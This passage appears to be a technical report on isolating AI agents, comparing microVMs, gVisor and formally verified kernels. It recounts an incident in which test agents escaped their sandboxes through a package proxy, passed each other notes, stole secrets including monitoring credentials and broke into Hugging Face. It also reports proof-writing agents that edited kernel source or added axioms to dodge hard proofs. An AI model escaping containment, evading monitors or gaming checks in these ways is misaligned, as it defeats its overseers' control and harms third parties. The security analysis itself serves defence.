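| Guest kernel | The attacker controls one virtual machine | No |

If an operator skips the jailer and runs Firecracker as administrator, Firecracker joins the TCB too.

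The programs that read the guest's output are easy to overlook. An agent's sandbox needs a channel for commands and results. In Bhardwaj's design, a small server inside the guest exchanges messages with a program outside. Lambda has a similar channel, and Agache and colleagues call its protocol important for security because the program on the host side serves many customers. An agent that controls the guest can send any reply, so the program outside has to handle malformed replies safely, however small the VMM is.

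Two flaws disclosed in the summer of 2026 showed that KVM can still expose the host to attack. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) describes Januscape, which became public on July 7 after 16 years in KVM. It could let an attacker with administrator rights in a virtual machine reach the host. A month later, The Hacker News (2026) reported another such flaw, Zapscape, which affected Linux 5.9 and later. Neither source reported any attacks, and the researcher who disclosed Zapscape said the published demonstration would need more work to succeed in a cloud. Zapscape was in KVM itself and did not depend on QEMU, so replacing QEMU with a smaller VMM would not have fixed it.

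### Cloud Hypervisor and Kata Containers

Cloud Hypervisor is another Rust VMM that uses KVM, and it shares much of its code with Firecracker. Northflank's *Firecracker vs Cloud Hypervisor* describes the two as similar in philosophy but different in features and supported guest systems. Cloud Hypervisor is for general cloud workloads, so it suits operators who need something Firecracker leaves out, but it gives them more VMM code to keep secure.

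Kata Containers, the Kubernetes option that gives each sandbox its own guest kernel, relies on a separate VMM. According to Northflank, Kata uses Cloud Hypervisor by default and can also use Firecracker or QEMU. Two companies that use Kata may therefore rely on very different amounts of VMM code. An operator should check which VMM Kata is configured to use, and whether the guest gets a virtual disk or a folder shared with the host.

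### How much host kernel code runs

Counts of permitted system calls do not show how much host kernel code runs. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) measured this directly for ordinary Linux programs, Docker containers, gVisor and Firecracker on the same type of server. Each ran four simple workloads for ten minutes apiece: calculating prime numbers, sending data over a network, allocating memory and writing files. A tool recorded every line of host kernel code that ran, and the researchers excluded lines that ran at least as often on an idle machine.

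The table shows how many distinct lines of the host kernel ran in at least one workload. The tested kernel had 806,318 lines in total because it included only part of Linux's source code.

| Platform | Host system calls permitted | Host kernel lines run | Share of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux program | About 350 | 63,163 | 7.8% |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 | 9.6% |
| Docker container | All but 44 | 90,595 | 11.2% |
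| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 | 11.3% |

gVisor permitted about a sixth as many host calls as Docker but used slightly more of the host kernel's code. Firecracker used 15% less than Docker, a modest saving for a design with a complete second kernel. Both used more than an ordinary program with no sandbox at all. Much of the extra code was additional checks and branches within functions that ordinary programs also use. Firecracker and gVisor also ran KVM code, which Docker containers do not need.

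Results for single workloads explain the difference between Firecracker and gVisor. In the file test, Firecracker ran about 13,600 lines of the host's file system code, while gVisor ran about 20,000, almost the same as Docker. Firecracker only wrote blocks to a disk image, but gVisor opened and managed files on the host. In the network test, Firecracker ran about 12,400 lines of the host's networking code and gVisor ran 19,000, even though gVisor has its own networking software.

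The results rule out ranking sandboxes only by the number of host calls they permit. gVisor may still be safer than Docker, because the study measured only code that runs during normal work, and Docker lets an attacker try many more calls that normal work does not use. Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of Linux kernel bugs in frequently used code. If that holds generally, most of the lines of code counted in the table are among the safest in the kernel.

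It also matters how much control the agent's program has over requests to the host kernel. In the memory test, the kernel function that assigns memory ran more than a million times for Docker but only 5,382 times for gVisor, because the Sentry requests large blocks and divides them up itself. The same host code ran in both cases, but under gVisor the agent's program had much less influence over when that code ran and with what arguments.

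Anjali and colleagues caution that simple tests give only a hint about security. The software has also changed since they tested gVisor, which was before Systrap and directfs became the defaults. They used its KVM method, which accounted for about 3,500 of its lines. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's newer figures count system calls, not lines of kernel code. The 2020 line counts are therefore evidence about the two designs rather than current measurements.

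### The case for microVMs

In his talk on July 1, 2026, Bhardwaj advised companies that build agent sandboxes to use microVMs from the start. He argued that it is hard to write a call filter for an unpredictable agent. gVisor avoids that problem, but an attacker who takes over the Sentry can still look for a second flaw in the host kernel, and Bhardwaj expects AI models to get better at combining such flaws. In a microVM, an agent that takes over the entire guest kernel still has to break through the virtualisation layer.

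He also says that in his experience, teams try containers, gVisor and other methods, then eventually want a virtual machine because their agents need a complete Linux system. A microVM makes it less likely that an operator will find a tool the sandbox cannot run and move that job to an ordinary container, which would expose the host kernel again.

Bhardwaj concedes that microVMs are slower at some tasks, share memory less flexibly and make GPUs harder to use. He still prefers them because engineers can often work around poor performance, while a company that loses its customers' trust after a breach may not regain it. He also expects more escapes from virtual machines as models improve.

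### The case for gVisor

The KVM flaws of 2026 support the gVisor developers' warning about relying on virtualisation hardware. KVM has full control of the host, so an attacker who can exploit a suitable flaw in it does not need a second flaw in the VMM, although Bhardwaj describes an escape from a microVM as a chain of attacks on KVM and then on a device. Under Systrap, an agent's program has no virtual machine from which to attack KVM, and it usually needs two separate flaws to escape.

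The comparison therefore depends heavily on how likely a usable KVM flaw is. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over a small VMM and then a 5% chance of getting from its restricted process into the host kernel. That route succeeds 0.25% of the time. Adding a 1% chance of a usable KVM flaw brings the total chance of an escape to about 1.2%, compared with 3% in the earlier gVisor example, while a 5% chance of a flaw brings it to about 5.2%.

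With the same figures but a large VMM that the attacker has a 50% chance of taking over, the totals would be about 3.5% and 7.4%. The small VMM removes roughly two percentage points in both cases, and almost all the remaining risk comes from KVM. Shrinking the VMM further would therefore achieve little. Patching the host kernel quickly and turning off KVM features that the guests don't need would each achieve more.

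gVisor also works in more places. Northflank notes that its default method needs no virtualisation hardware. Many companies rent virtual machines from a cloud provider, and they can run microVMs inside these only if the provider allows one virtual machine to run within another. AWS avoids the problem for Lambda by running Firecracker directly on physical machines. For a company without that option, the realistic alternative to gVisor may be an ordinary container, which is weaker than either.

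*The Ideal Versus the Real* (Randal, 2019) reviews the history of virtual machines and containers since the 1950s and concludes that the common view of virtual machines as the secure choice and containers as the fast one does not match that history or the threats of the time. The comparison here also suggests caution about ranking the technologies by type, since a virtual machine with a large VMM, optional devices and an old host kernel may be easier to escape than a carefully configured gVisor sandbox.

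### Which threats each handles better

MicroVMs protect better than gVisor against flaws in the host's file system and networking code, because less of that code handles the agent's requests. They are also the better choice for an agent that needs administrator rights, unusual kernel features or software that gVisor cannot run. gVisor with Systrap protects better against flaws in KVM and in virtual devices, because it uses neither. Both protect the host from flaws like Copy Fail, which an agent exploits by attacking a Linux feature directly.

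The billing agent has to install compilers and test tools that nobody can list in advance, so a microVM is a good fit if the company has suitable machines and patches its host kernels quickly. If the agent only ran short Python calculations on rented virtual machines, gVisor would be more practical.

Neither design controls what the agent can do through a service it has permission to use. The Stack, a technology news site, compared Bhardwaj's talk with OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident and noted that, by that account, the sandboxes' design was not the problem.

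## Formally verified kernels and hypervisors

An agent in a microVM still depends on KVM and the rest of the host kernel, which are too large for anyone to check completely. An alternative is a kernel or hypervisor small enough for a mathematical proof that it works as intended. In the flaw-count model, a proof reduces *d*, the number of serious flaws per line, to almost zero for the code it covers. The benefit to an operator depends on how much of the TCB that code makes up.

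### What a proof of correctness covers

Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification, a mathematical statement of what the program should do. The proof covers every possible input and every order of events, whereas testing checks only the cases that somebody tried. Software called a proof assistant checks each step, so nobody has to trust the person who wrote the proof. In 1972, Anderson wanted this kind of complete analysis for a reference monitor.

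The best-known verified kernel is seL4, a microkernel whose developers completed their first proof in 2009. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives its size as about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Kit, the first kernel to have its program code verified, had only about 300 lines and ran on an imaginary computer.

seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a record, kept by the kernel, that gives a program particular rights to an object such as a page of memory. Programs can use their capabilities but can't forge new ones. A small example of a property that researchers can prove about such a system is that a component without a capability to a memory page cannot change it. More exactly:

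if component *c* has no authority to write to page *p*, then *p* has the same contents after any step by *c* as before it.

"Authority" here must include any capability that *c* could obtain from another component. In the billing example, *c* might be the agent's sandbox and *p* a page holding another customer's files. The property covers every system call the agent could make, including malformed ones that no tester would think of.

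### From the specification to machine code

The proof that seL4 works correctly connects four descriptions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification describes what each system call does, but not how.
2. The executable specification adds the how. The developers wrote it as a program in Haskell, a language close to mathematics, and translated it automatically for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.
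3. The C code is the kernel's actual source. It uses only a part of the C language whose meaning the researchers had defined in Isabelle/HOL.
4. The machine code is what the compiler produces and the processor runs.

At each stage, the proof shows that the more detailed version can do only what the version above it allows. If the abstract specification never lets a component change a page without authority, the C code never does either.

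The 2009 seL4 proof covered the kernel only down to its C code and relied on the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code being correct. The seL4 project has since proved that the specification implies the security properties its users want. It has also added tools that compare the machine code with the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler on supported processors.

According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or roughly 23 lines of proof for every line of C. At that rate, the 120,000 lines of KVM would need almost three million lines of proof, even if they were as easy to verify as seL4's.

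### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity means that a component cannot change data without authority, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn data without authority. Confidentiality is harder to state because a component can learn a secret without reading it. For example, if a system call fails only when another customer's file is empty, the agent can tell from the error that the file is empty.

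Researchers define noninterference by comparing two runs of a system that differ only in a secret. If the agent cannot tell the runs apart before a step, it must not be able to tell them apart afterwards. NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute where seL4 was developed, announced a proof of a version of noninterference for the kernel's C code, then 8,830 lines long. The proof applied only if operators turned off direct memory access by devices and the delivery of device interrupts, and it did not cover leaks through timing.

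seL4's integrity and confidentiality guarantees also depend on how an operator sets up the system. The seL4 project explains that integrity holds only if the operator has not given isolated components write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately, so an operator who puts two customers' agents in the same group has no proof that one agent's secrets are safe from the other.

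### What the proof assumes

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually frank about what could still go wrong. The hardware must work as the mathematical model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of boot code are outside the proof, although developers have reviewed them by hand. The treatment of virtual memory is also less rigorous than the rest. The researchers proved the conditions they thought necessary for the kernel's own use of memory, but the proof assistant could not check that their list was complete.

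The confidentiality proof also assumes that there are no timing channels. An agent might learn something about a neighbouring program from how long its own memory accesses take, because the two share parts of the processor. The integrity proof does not need this assumption, so a timing channel can leak a secret but does not let the agent change another program's memory. Rob Sison of UNSW Sydney was due to report at the 2026 seL4 Summit on a continuing effort to prove that seL4 can block these channels, according to the abstracts published by seL4 (2026).

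The deployed version must also be the version that the researchers verified. According to an older list of caveats from the seL4 project, only one version, for a single 32-bit Arm platform, had the full set of proofs. Researchers have since extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm, including the virtual processors that a guest system needs. But Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW group behind much of this work, lists the multicore version as unfinished on its page *The seL4 verification project*. This matters for running agents on servers, which may have dozens of cores. One proposal is to run a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

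Finally, the specification has to describe what people wanted. If a company gives the billing agent a capability to send messages to a package proxy, seL4 will deliver those messages correctly, including any that attack the proxy. The agent may then reach the internet even though the kernel has met its specification.

### Drivers and guest systems beside a verified kernel

Because seL4 is a microkernel, its device drivers run outside the kernel, but an unverified driver can still endanger the rest of the system if its device uses direct memory access (DMA), as many disk controllers and network cards do. These devices write to memory without going through the processor's usual checks, and the driver sets the address. If an attacker takes over the driver, the device may overwrite the kernel, so the driver is in the TCB even though it has no special privileges on the processor.

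Many machines have an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can use. It can remove a device's driver from the TCB, but the IOMMU and the code that configures it then become part of the TCB. The seL4 proofs assume that DMA devices are absent or behave well, and Heiser's group was still working on a clean model of IOMMU support in 2026.

The table applies the earlier test to a machine where seL4 runs the agent's Linux system in a virtual machine. The property is again "code in the sandbox cannot take over the host".

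| Component | Result if it fails completely | In the TCB? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's guest Linux | The attacker controls one virtual machine | No |
| VMM, running with few capabilities | The attacker controls a program that seL4 still confines | No |
| Driver for a DMA device, without an IOMMU | The device can overwrite the kernel | Yes |
| The same driver, with a correctly configured IOMMU | The attacker controls the device and the memory assigned to it | No |
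| IOMMU and the code that configures it, where the design relies on them | A device can overwrite the kernel | Yes |
| Program that hands out capabilities at the start | The agent may receive access to everything | Yes |

A guest Linux can enter the TCB when it does work for other parts of the system. Suppose the company runs a second Linux in its own virtual machine to reuse Linux's network drivers, and puts the firewall there too. If an IOMMU confines its network card, that Linux is outside the TCB for "cannot take over the host". It is still inside the TCB for "cannot reach the internet", because even with a verified kernel beneath it, an attacker who uses a flaw in Linux to take control of it can change the firewall's rules.

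The flaw-count model shows how much such components matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a kernel has 10,000 lines, a proof covers 8,500 of them, and unproved code has one serious flaw per 100,000 lines. Against an attacker who finds every flaw, the proof lowers the chance of a usable flaw from about 10% to 1.5%. If the TCB also includes a driver with 100,000 unproved lines, the proof lowers the chance only from 67% to 64%. An operator here should confine or replace the driver before extending the kernel proof.

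Some researchers are verifying the drivers themselves. The 2026 summit abstracts describe how engineers at Galois verified an existing network driver written in C. They had to work out the device's behaviour from a manufacturer's datasheet. A group at UNSW notes that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, and is extracting its models of device behaviour from the hardware's design files instead. This is possible only when those files are open.

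### SeKVM and the Nitro Isolation Engine

SeKVM is a research version of KVM that Columbia Engineering (2021) presented as the first formally verified system for cloud computing. Its developers split KVM into a small core that controls access to virtual machines' data and a much larger part that includes the host's Linux kernel. They proved that the core is correct and that the larger part cannot break the confidentiality or integrity of a virtual machine's data, even if an attacker controls that part. The drivers, schedulers and file systems in the larger part have not been proved correct. Ordinary KVM does not have this split, so its operators do not get this protection.

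AWS has put a similar split into commercial use. Its Nitro Hypervisor runs the virtual machines that customers rent, and it used to enforce their isolation while also handling drivers and business rules. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains how AWS moved the enforcement into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it no longer has direct access to their data. Only the engine can carry out operations that touch customer data, and it checks each request from the hypervisor. The engine also clears memory before another customer can use it.

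InfoQ (2026) reported in June that the Nitro Isolation Engine was available on AWS's new Graviton5 servers, where it is always on. The proof has about 330,000 lines, up from the 260,000 that Mulligan (2025) reported six months earlier in *Nitro Isolation Engine*. One of its many small results is that if the engine receives a request to turn on a virtual processor that is already running, it returns a particular error code and leaves everything else unchanged.

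The exact coverage is easy to overstate. Mulligan's announcement described a proof for all operations. In a conference abstract from 2026, Chong, Dockins and colleagues give a narrower list:

- the main calls for managing virtual machines, such as creating them and assigning their memory
- power management for guests and various utility calls
- some of the engine's responses when the processor stops a guest because of a memory error.

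The developers had not yet covered management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller, which tells a guest when a device needs attention. For the operations on the list, they proved that the code does what the specification requires, always finishes and makes no memory errors. They also proved confidentiality and integrity for guests. Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, so they could check whether the specification matches what customers expect.

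The Nitro Isolation Engine separates only the virtual machines that AWS rents out. If a company runs ten agents in ten containers on one virtual machine, that machine's Linux kernel separates them, and AWS's proof does not cover whether one agent can reach another. To rely on the proof for separation between agents, the company would have to rent a virtual machine for each one.

### What pKVM's certificate means

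Protected KVM (pKVM) is Google's hypervisor for Android phones. It protects the Android kernel and virtual machines from each other. In August 2025 it received a Level 5 certificate under SESIP, a security evaluation scheme for connected devices. Google called it the first software of its kind for consumer electronics to reach that level. According to Google's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software*, the evidence came from an outside laboratory, Dekra, which analysed pKVM for vulnerabilities and tried to break in, at the most demanding level the standard offers.

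The certificate is good evidence that skilled attackers would find pKVM hard to break, but it does not prove mathematically that pKVM is correct. Anderson's objection to trial attacks applies here too.

Researchers at Cambridge tried a method between testing and proof, described in *Ghost in the Android Shell* (Memarian, Simner and colleagues, 2025). They wrote a full specification of pKVM's main operations in C, the language pKVM is written in, and automatically checked pKVM's behaviour against it during tests. The specification and its supporting code came to about 14,000 lines, more than pKVM's 11,000, but the whole effort took only about one person-year, compared with the roughly 30 that Google's developers had spent on pKVM. The method found several critical bugs in a small, well-tested hypervisor that was already in use, which is further evidence that small size and ordinary testing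 are not enough to rule out such bugs.

The specification leaves out virtual machines' access to devices, the interrupt controller and the IOMMU. AWS has left nearly the same areas for later, and one of seL4's main assumptions concerns DMA. Devices are hard to verify because the hardware's behaviour is complicated and, as Memarian and colleagues found, its documentation is not always clear. An operator comparing verified products should therefore ask about devices first, and give each sandbox as few as possible.

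### Rust kernels without a complete proof

Asterinas, a kernel written in Rust that can run many Linux programs, takes a less laborious approach. Like a VMM, a kernel must bypass Rust's memory protection in places, and programmers have to mark such code as "unsafe". Asterinas confines this code to one central framework, and the rest of the kernel, including drivers and file systems, uses only the safe part of the language.

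The TCB for the property "the kernel makes no memory errors" is then mainly the framework, the compiler and the hardware, so a reviewer can concentrate on far less code than in Linux. But the TCB for "code in the sandbox cannot take over the host" still includes the rest of the kernel, because a file system written in safe Rust can omit a permission check, the kind of mistake behind most of Artifactory's summer flaws. A proof of functional correctness would rule out such a mistake if the specification described the permission rules.

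Asterinas offers much more than a microkernel does. Formally verifying a complete system of that kind has so far taken too much work for most developers, so confining unsafe code may be their best practical option. The choice between the two approaches depends on the amount of work verification requires, which has recently fallen.

### Proofs written by AI

Before 2025, AI models could help with parts of proofs but seldom completed large ones. According to *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a tutorial for the verification language F*, this changed in late 2025, when coding agents gained access to better models. Agents can now write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs.

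The seL4 proofs have become a test for AI systems that write proofs. *PROMISE* (2026) recommends them because they cover abstract specifications, C code and security properties in one maintained collection. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on them. However, people had already written the specifications and divided the work into theorems, so the result does not mean that the system could have verified three-quarters of seL4 by itself.

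The strongest evidence comes from xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that universities use for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report that they verified it in 102 days with many copies of Claude Code working in parallel. They had no framework for this kind of proof at the start and built one as they went. The table compares the result with seL4's 2009 figures for code, proof and effort.

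| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | About 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines, a fifth of them generated by tools |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days, by two researchers with AI agents |
| Boot and assembly code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Devices with DMA | Assumed absent or well-behaved | Proved for a model of one disk controller |
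| Several processor cores | In progress | Proved |
| Confidentiality | Proved, except for timing channels | Not proved |

The xv6 proof covers the machine code directly, so the compiler is not in the TCB. The researchers proved that no ordinary program, even a malicious one, can corrupt the kernel's memory. They also added a simple sandbox to xv6 and proved that a program inside it cannot change any files, except through files that were already open when it started. They did not prove that one program cannot read another's data, so the result does not guarantee that customers' files stay secret from an agent. Nor did they prove that a program will ever finish its work.

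Kaashoek and Zeldovich found ten bugs in the xv6 kernel and one in a program that comes with it, although teachers and students had used xv6 for years. One kernel bug had gone unnoticed because people tested xv6 only on an emulator that starts up differently from hardware that follows the official specification. They also found a mistake in the official mathematical model of the processor. Every proof about software on that model had depended on it, which shows that assuming a hardware model is correct is a real risk. To reduce this risk, they compared their model with an emulator, a physical board and a simulated chip.

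The agents also tried to avoid difficult proofs. When one could not prove a function in the file system correct, it changed the kernel's source code to make the proof easier. On another attempt it added an axiom, a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. The researchers noticed the first change because agents could not alter the official copy of xv6, and the second because an automatic report listed every axiom the final theorem used. The function was impossible to prove correct because of a bug elsewhere in the kernel.

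A more worrying mistake was in the statement of a theorem. The researchers wanted to prove that files survive a power failure, but for a time the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so the proof was valid but almost useless. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it and learned of the problem only when they asked whether the project was finished. A proof assistant can't detect this kind of error, so people still have to read the final theorem and its assumptions closely.

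The two researchers also had to guide the agents, which were poor at choosing useful abstractions, such as describing the file system as files and directories instead of blocks on a disk. Several times, the agents worked for days without progress until the researchers restarted them with a clearer goal. The researchers' instructions were about three times as long as their paper. Both have long experience with operating systems and verification, and a company without such people might need much longer.

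Operators may save the most on maintenance. Memarian and colleagues name the effort of updating proofs as one of the main obstacles to verification, since a kernel that cannot change soon becomes unusable. Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed and recompiled xv6, an agent repaired the affected proofs within several hours. If this also works for larger systems, developers could fix a verified hypervisor or add a feature without leaving its proof out of date for months.

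AI systems have also produced very long machine-checked proofs in mathematics. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* notes that people needed six years to write a machine-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, so the recent proofs are good evidence that writing and checking long arguments now takes much less effort. They are not evidence that any kernel is secure. Mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem says before anyone proves it, but kernel developers have to write the specification themselves and match it to real devices. As proofs take less effort, these two tasks will make up more of the remaining work.

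### Whether anyone runs agents on a verified kernel

Any AWS customer who runs an agent on a Graviton5 server already relies on the Nitro Isolation Engine. The verified part separates the customer's virtual machine from other customers' machines, but the kernel that the agent uses directly is still an unverified one, such as ordinary Linux. Anthropic and Bhardwaj of OpenAI have described agent sandboxes that use operating-system sandboxes, gVisor and virtual machines, and neither mentions a verified kernel.

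There is less sign of agents running on seL4. None of the abstracts for its 2026 summit describes a sandbox for AI agents, although one describes agents that help engineers build systems on seL4. This is weak evidence, since a company could sandbox agents on seL4 without presenting the work there. The closest project is Carrels, a prototype from UNSW that runs small services in isolated containers on seL4 and can start, stop and move them while the system runs. Its developer, Guangtao Zhu, says the use of seL4 on servers remains underexplored.

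The billing agent would also need Linux compilers and test tools, so a company that chose seL4 would probably run Linux as a guest on it. Engineers have done this for years in vehicles and other embedded devices, where the set of programs rarely changes. A service that opens and closes thousands of agent sandboxes a day would need much more unverified software to create virtual machines, assign their memory and connect their disks, and some of that software would be in the TCB.

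## Services the agent may call are part of the boundary

Even a flawless kernel or hypervisor delivers the messages an agent is allowed to send, and what happens next depends on the service that receives them. A service is worth calling only if it can do something the sandbox can't, such as contact the internet or store files where others can read them. An attacker who takes over the service gains the same ability, so every reachable service is in the TCB for at least one security property. The table gives examples for the billing agent.

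| Service | What it can do that the sandbox cannot | Property that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | Contact public package collections | Code in the sandbox cannot reach the internet |
| Source code server | Change the company's other programs | The agent can change only the billing program |
| Log collector | Keep a permanent record of the agent's commands | The agent cannot alter its own record |
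| Online service that runs the AI model | Store files for its customers | The company's files stay with the company |

The TCB also includes whatever the service relies on, including its host machine, that machine's kernel and its administrators' passwords. A service that several agents share may also let them communicate, even if each agent has its own virtual machine. A service that another company runs can change without notice. Anthropic points out that a company can read the code of a tool it installs and stay on one version, but a remote tool may start to behave differently after someone has approved it.

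### The design OpenAI intended

Before July 2026, OpenAI ran its research agents in containers with a command line, Python and other tools. According to OpenAI's technical report, its engineers controlled network access separately from the container, which should keep an agent off the internet even if it escapes. The containers got their packages from Artifactory, JFrog's commercial package proxy, which OpenAI ran on its own machines. Some workloads could also use a web cache that provided internet content under centrally managed rules.

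The ExploitGym hacking tests had no direct internet access. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and said that agents could use the network only to install packages.

OpenAI gave many workloads the same Artifactory credential. Its timeline refers to "reader credentials", but the agents could also write files with them. From May, agents used files to leave notes for one another, which did not require exploiting a software flaw. A credential that allowed only downloads would have prevented this.

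### Three months of warning signs

OpenAI's technical report lists events at the proxy from April onwards, some of which the company understood only when it investigated later.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent wrote a file to the proxy, the first known case | None recorded |
| May 12 | An agent left a note asking others for a missing file | None recorded |
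| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the proxy | One team saw some of this activity |
| June 26 | Agents became administrators of the proxy | None until the next day |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | Staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–5 | The proxy broke down under the agents' activity, and responders found signs of the takeover | OpenAI took the proxy offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7 |
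| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | None until July 19 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of the proxy's cloud permissions | OpenAI stopped the tests and began a wider investigation |

Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely agrees and concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals should have led to an earlier response.

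During the July rebuild, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions it knew to be vulnerable and limited the kinds of request that agents could make, but the proxy was still the same product with the same internet connection. The rebuilt version began taking traffic early on July 6, and agents were back on the internet just under 47 hours later. Blocking known problems in a large product reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, because any function nobody thought to block stays available.

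Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face. They also gained full control of at least one production machine and copied four private code repositories and some private data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

### Which other layers failed

The Stack judged that the sandboxes' design was not the problem. It relied on early disclosures in which OpenAI blamed a zero-day in the package proxy. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation. Both were right about how the agents reached the internet, but the technical report also records two failures of isolation between containers and the machines they ran on.

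The first was on July 9, when an agent gained administrator rights on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. A second agent did the same independently that night. It then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. Keeping network control separate from the container therefore worked as intended for direct connections, but the agent got out through the proxy.

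The second failure, on July 19, was in the cluster that ran the proxy. Agents that controlled the proxy broke out of its container and took over the host machine, whose Linux kernel had a publicly known flaw. They also gained administrator access to the whole cluster. That day they read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They used stolen credentials to create new public entry points to OpenAI's cloud network, which may have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic. OpenAI states that these attacks on its infrastructure played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which had happened the week before.

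The technical report records no escape through a hypervisor. Modal, a cloud company, also says its isolation held when agents took over an application that a customer ran there without requiring a login.

OpenAI did not require microVMs for all workloads in this research environment until July 20. The Stack had described microVMs as OpenAI's approach because Bhardwaj, an engineer, recommended them in a talk on July 1, but that recommendation doesn't show what every team was using. The sandboxes had a weakness, and press accounts overstated their security.

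However, stronger sandboxes alone would probably not have stopped the escape. Agents had reached the internet through the proxy on July 8, before the recorded takeovers of the virtual machine, and a microVM does not change how a proxy handles the requests it accepts. If OpenAI had instead removed the proxy and kept its containers, the agent that took over the virtual machine on July 9 would have had only the direct route, which the network controls had just blocked. It might still have found another way out later.

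In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) blames the design. The agents were isolated, but all could reach one shared component with network access. Horatau compares this with modern browsers, whose developers assume an attacker will eventually escape the sandbox, so they build further defences around it. The comparison is fair, although OpenAI did have further defences, which covered the direct route to the internet much better than the route through the proxy.

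### JFrog's reply

JFrog emphasises that OpenAI ran Artifactory itself instead of using JFrog's cloud service. It also points to the upload credential, which it says someone had left behind and agents turned into a shared memory. It advises operators to assume that agents will find and use anything they can access.

According to JFrog's release notes, quoted by the software blog ToolsLib (2026), the flaws fixed in late July could together lead to a critical attack if an administrator had turned on anonymous access, which lets people use the server without logging in. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production. OpenAI's report mentions parts of the proxy's storage that anyone could read without logging in, which is consistent with JFrog's explanation.

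Better settings would not have been enough. JFrog's advisories list a flaw, published on August 12, in which Artifactory could give an internal access token to someone who had not logged in, even with anonymous access turned off. The critical flaw of August 28 affected the default configuration. An operator who had followed all of JFrog's advice in June would still have been running a product with serious unknown flaws, and sandboxed agents could still have sent it requests.

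The quick repairs that JFrog emphasises are similarly limited, because a patch can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported yet, and the agents kept finding new ones. JFrog says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, which is fast for a company that runs its own servers.

### OpenAI's plan for independent layers

On July 20, OpenAI blocked the research environment's access to Artifactory, and it later removed the product from that environment altogether. It also began by denying all outbound network access. Its longer-term plan assumes that attackers may take over any single workload, service or machine, and adds several protections:

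- High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Two separate layers of network control apply, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster.
- High-risk workloads may not reach the internet even indirectly, except through a cached service for specific tasks.
- Workloads and the services around them may not change their own network restrictions.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces the services that sandboxes can still reach.

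The plan covers the proxy as well as the container, so it addresses the route the agents used. The two layers of network control are independent only if no single administrator account can change both. A shared account is a realistic concern because, on July 19, agents took credentials for the monitoring tool from the same store as keys for the proxy. An operator can reduce the risk by giving each layer its own administrators and keeping their credentials in separate places.

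If the cached service returns only pages that OpenAI has already saved, an agent cannot use it to contact an outside site. OpenAI may permit the service to fetch live pages for some other research workloads, case by case. The service then has an internet connection, and an agent can send information out in the address of a page it requests.

### Allowlists as grants of capability

The network filter that failed in Claude Cowork was much simpler than Artifactory, but it was also on a permitted route. It checked each request against an allowlist of internet destinations the agent's code may contact, but it did not check whose account the request would use.

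Anthropic now considers it better to think of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" than to think of the list as a filter on destinations, as it had before. Permission to contact a service gives an agent every function the service offers, so an operator who lets an agent contact a code-hosting site to read public code may also be letting it publish code there. OpenAI's web cache had this weakness. It was meant to give workloads access to internet content, but in May agents used it to publish a repository and a program on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the July break-in.

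To fix Cowork, Anthropic added a small proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy forwards a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries the temporary token issued to that virtual machine. It runs there because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests from those of other programs.

A proxy inside the virtual machine depends on the guest kernel to keep the agent from going around it. Anthropic says that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive if the agent gained administrator rights in the virtual machine. The guest kernel is therefore probably in the TCB for "the files stay here", although it is outside the TCB for "cannot take over the computer". A proxy on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, could in principle make the same check without relying on the guest kernel, but it would put more code that handles the agent's traffic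 on the computer Anthropic wants to protect.

### Whether new custom code is the weak part

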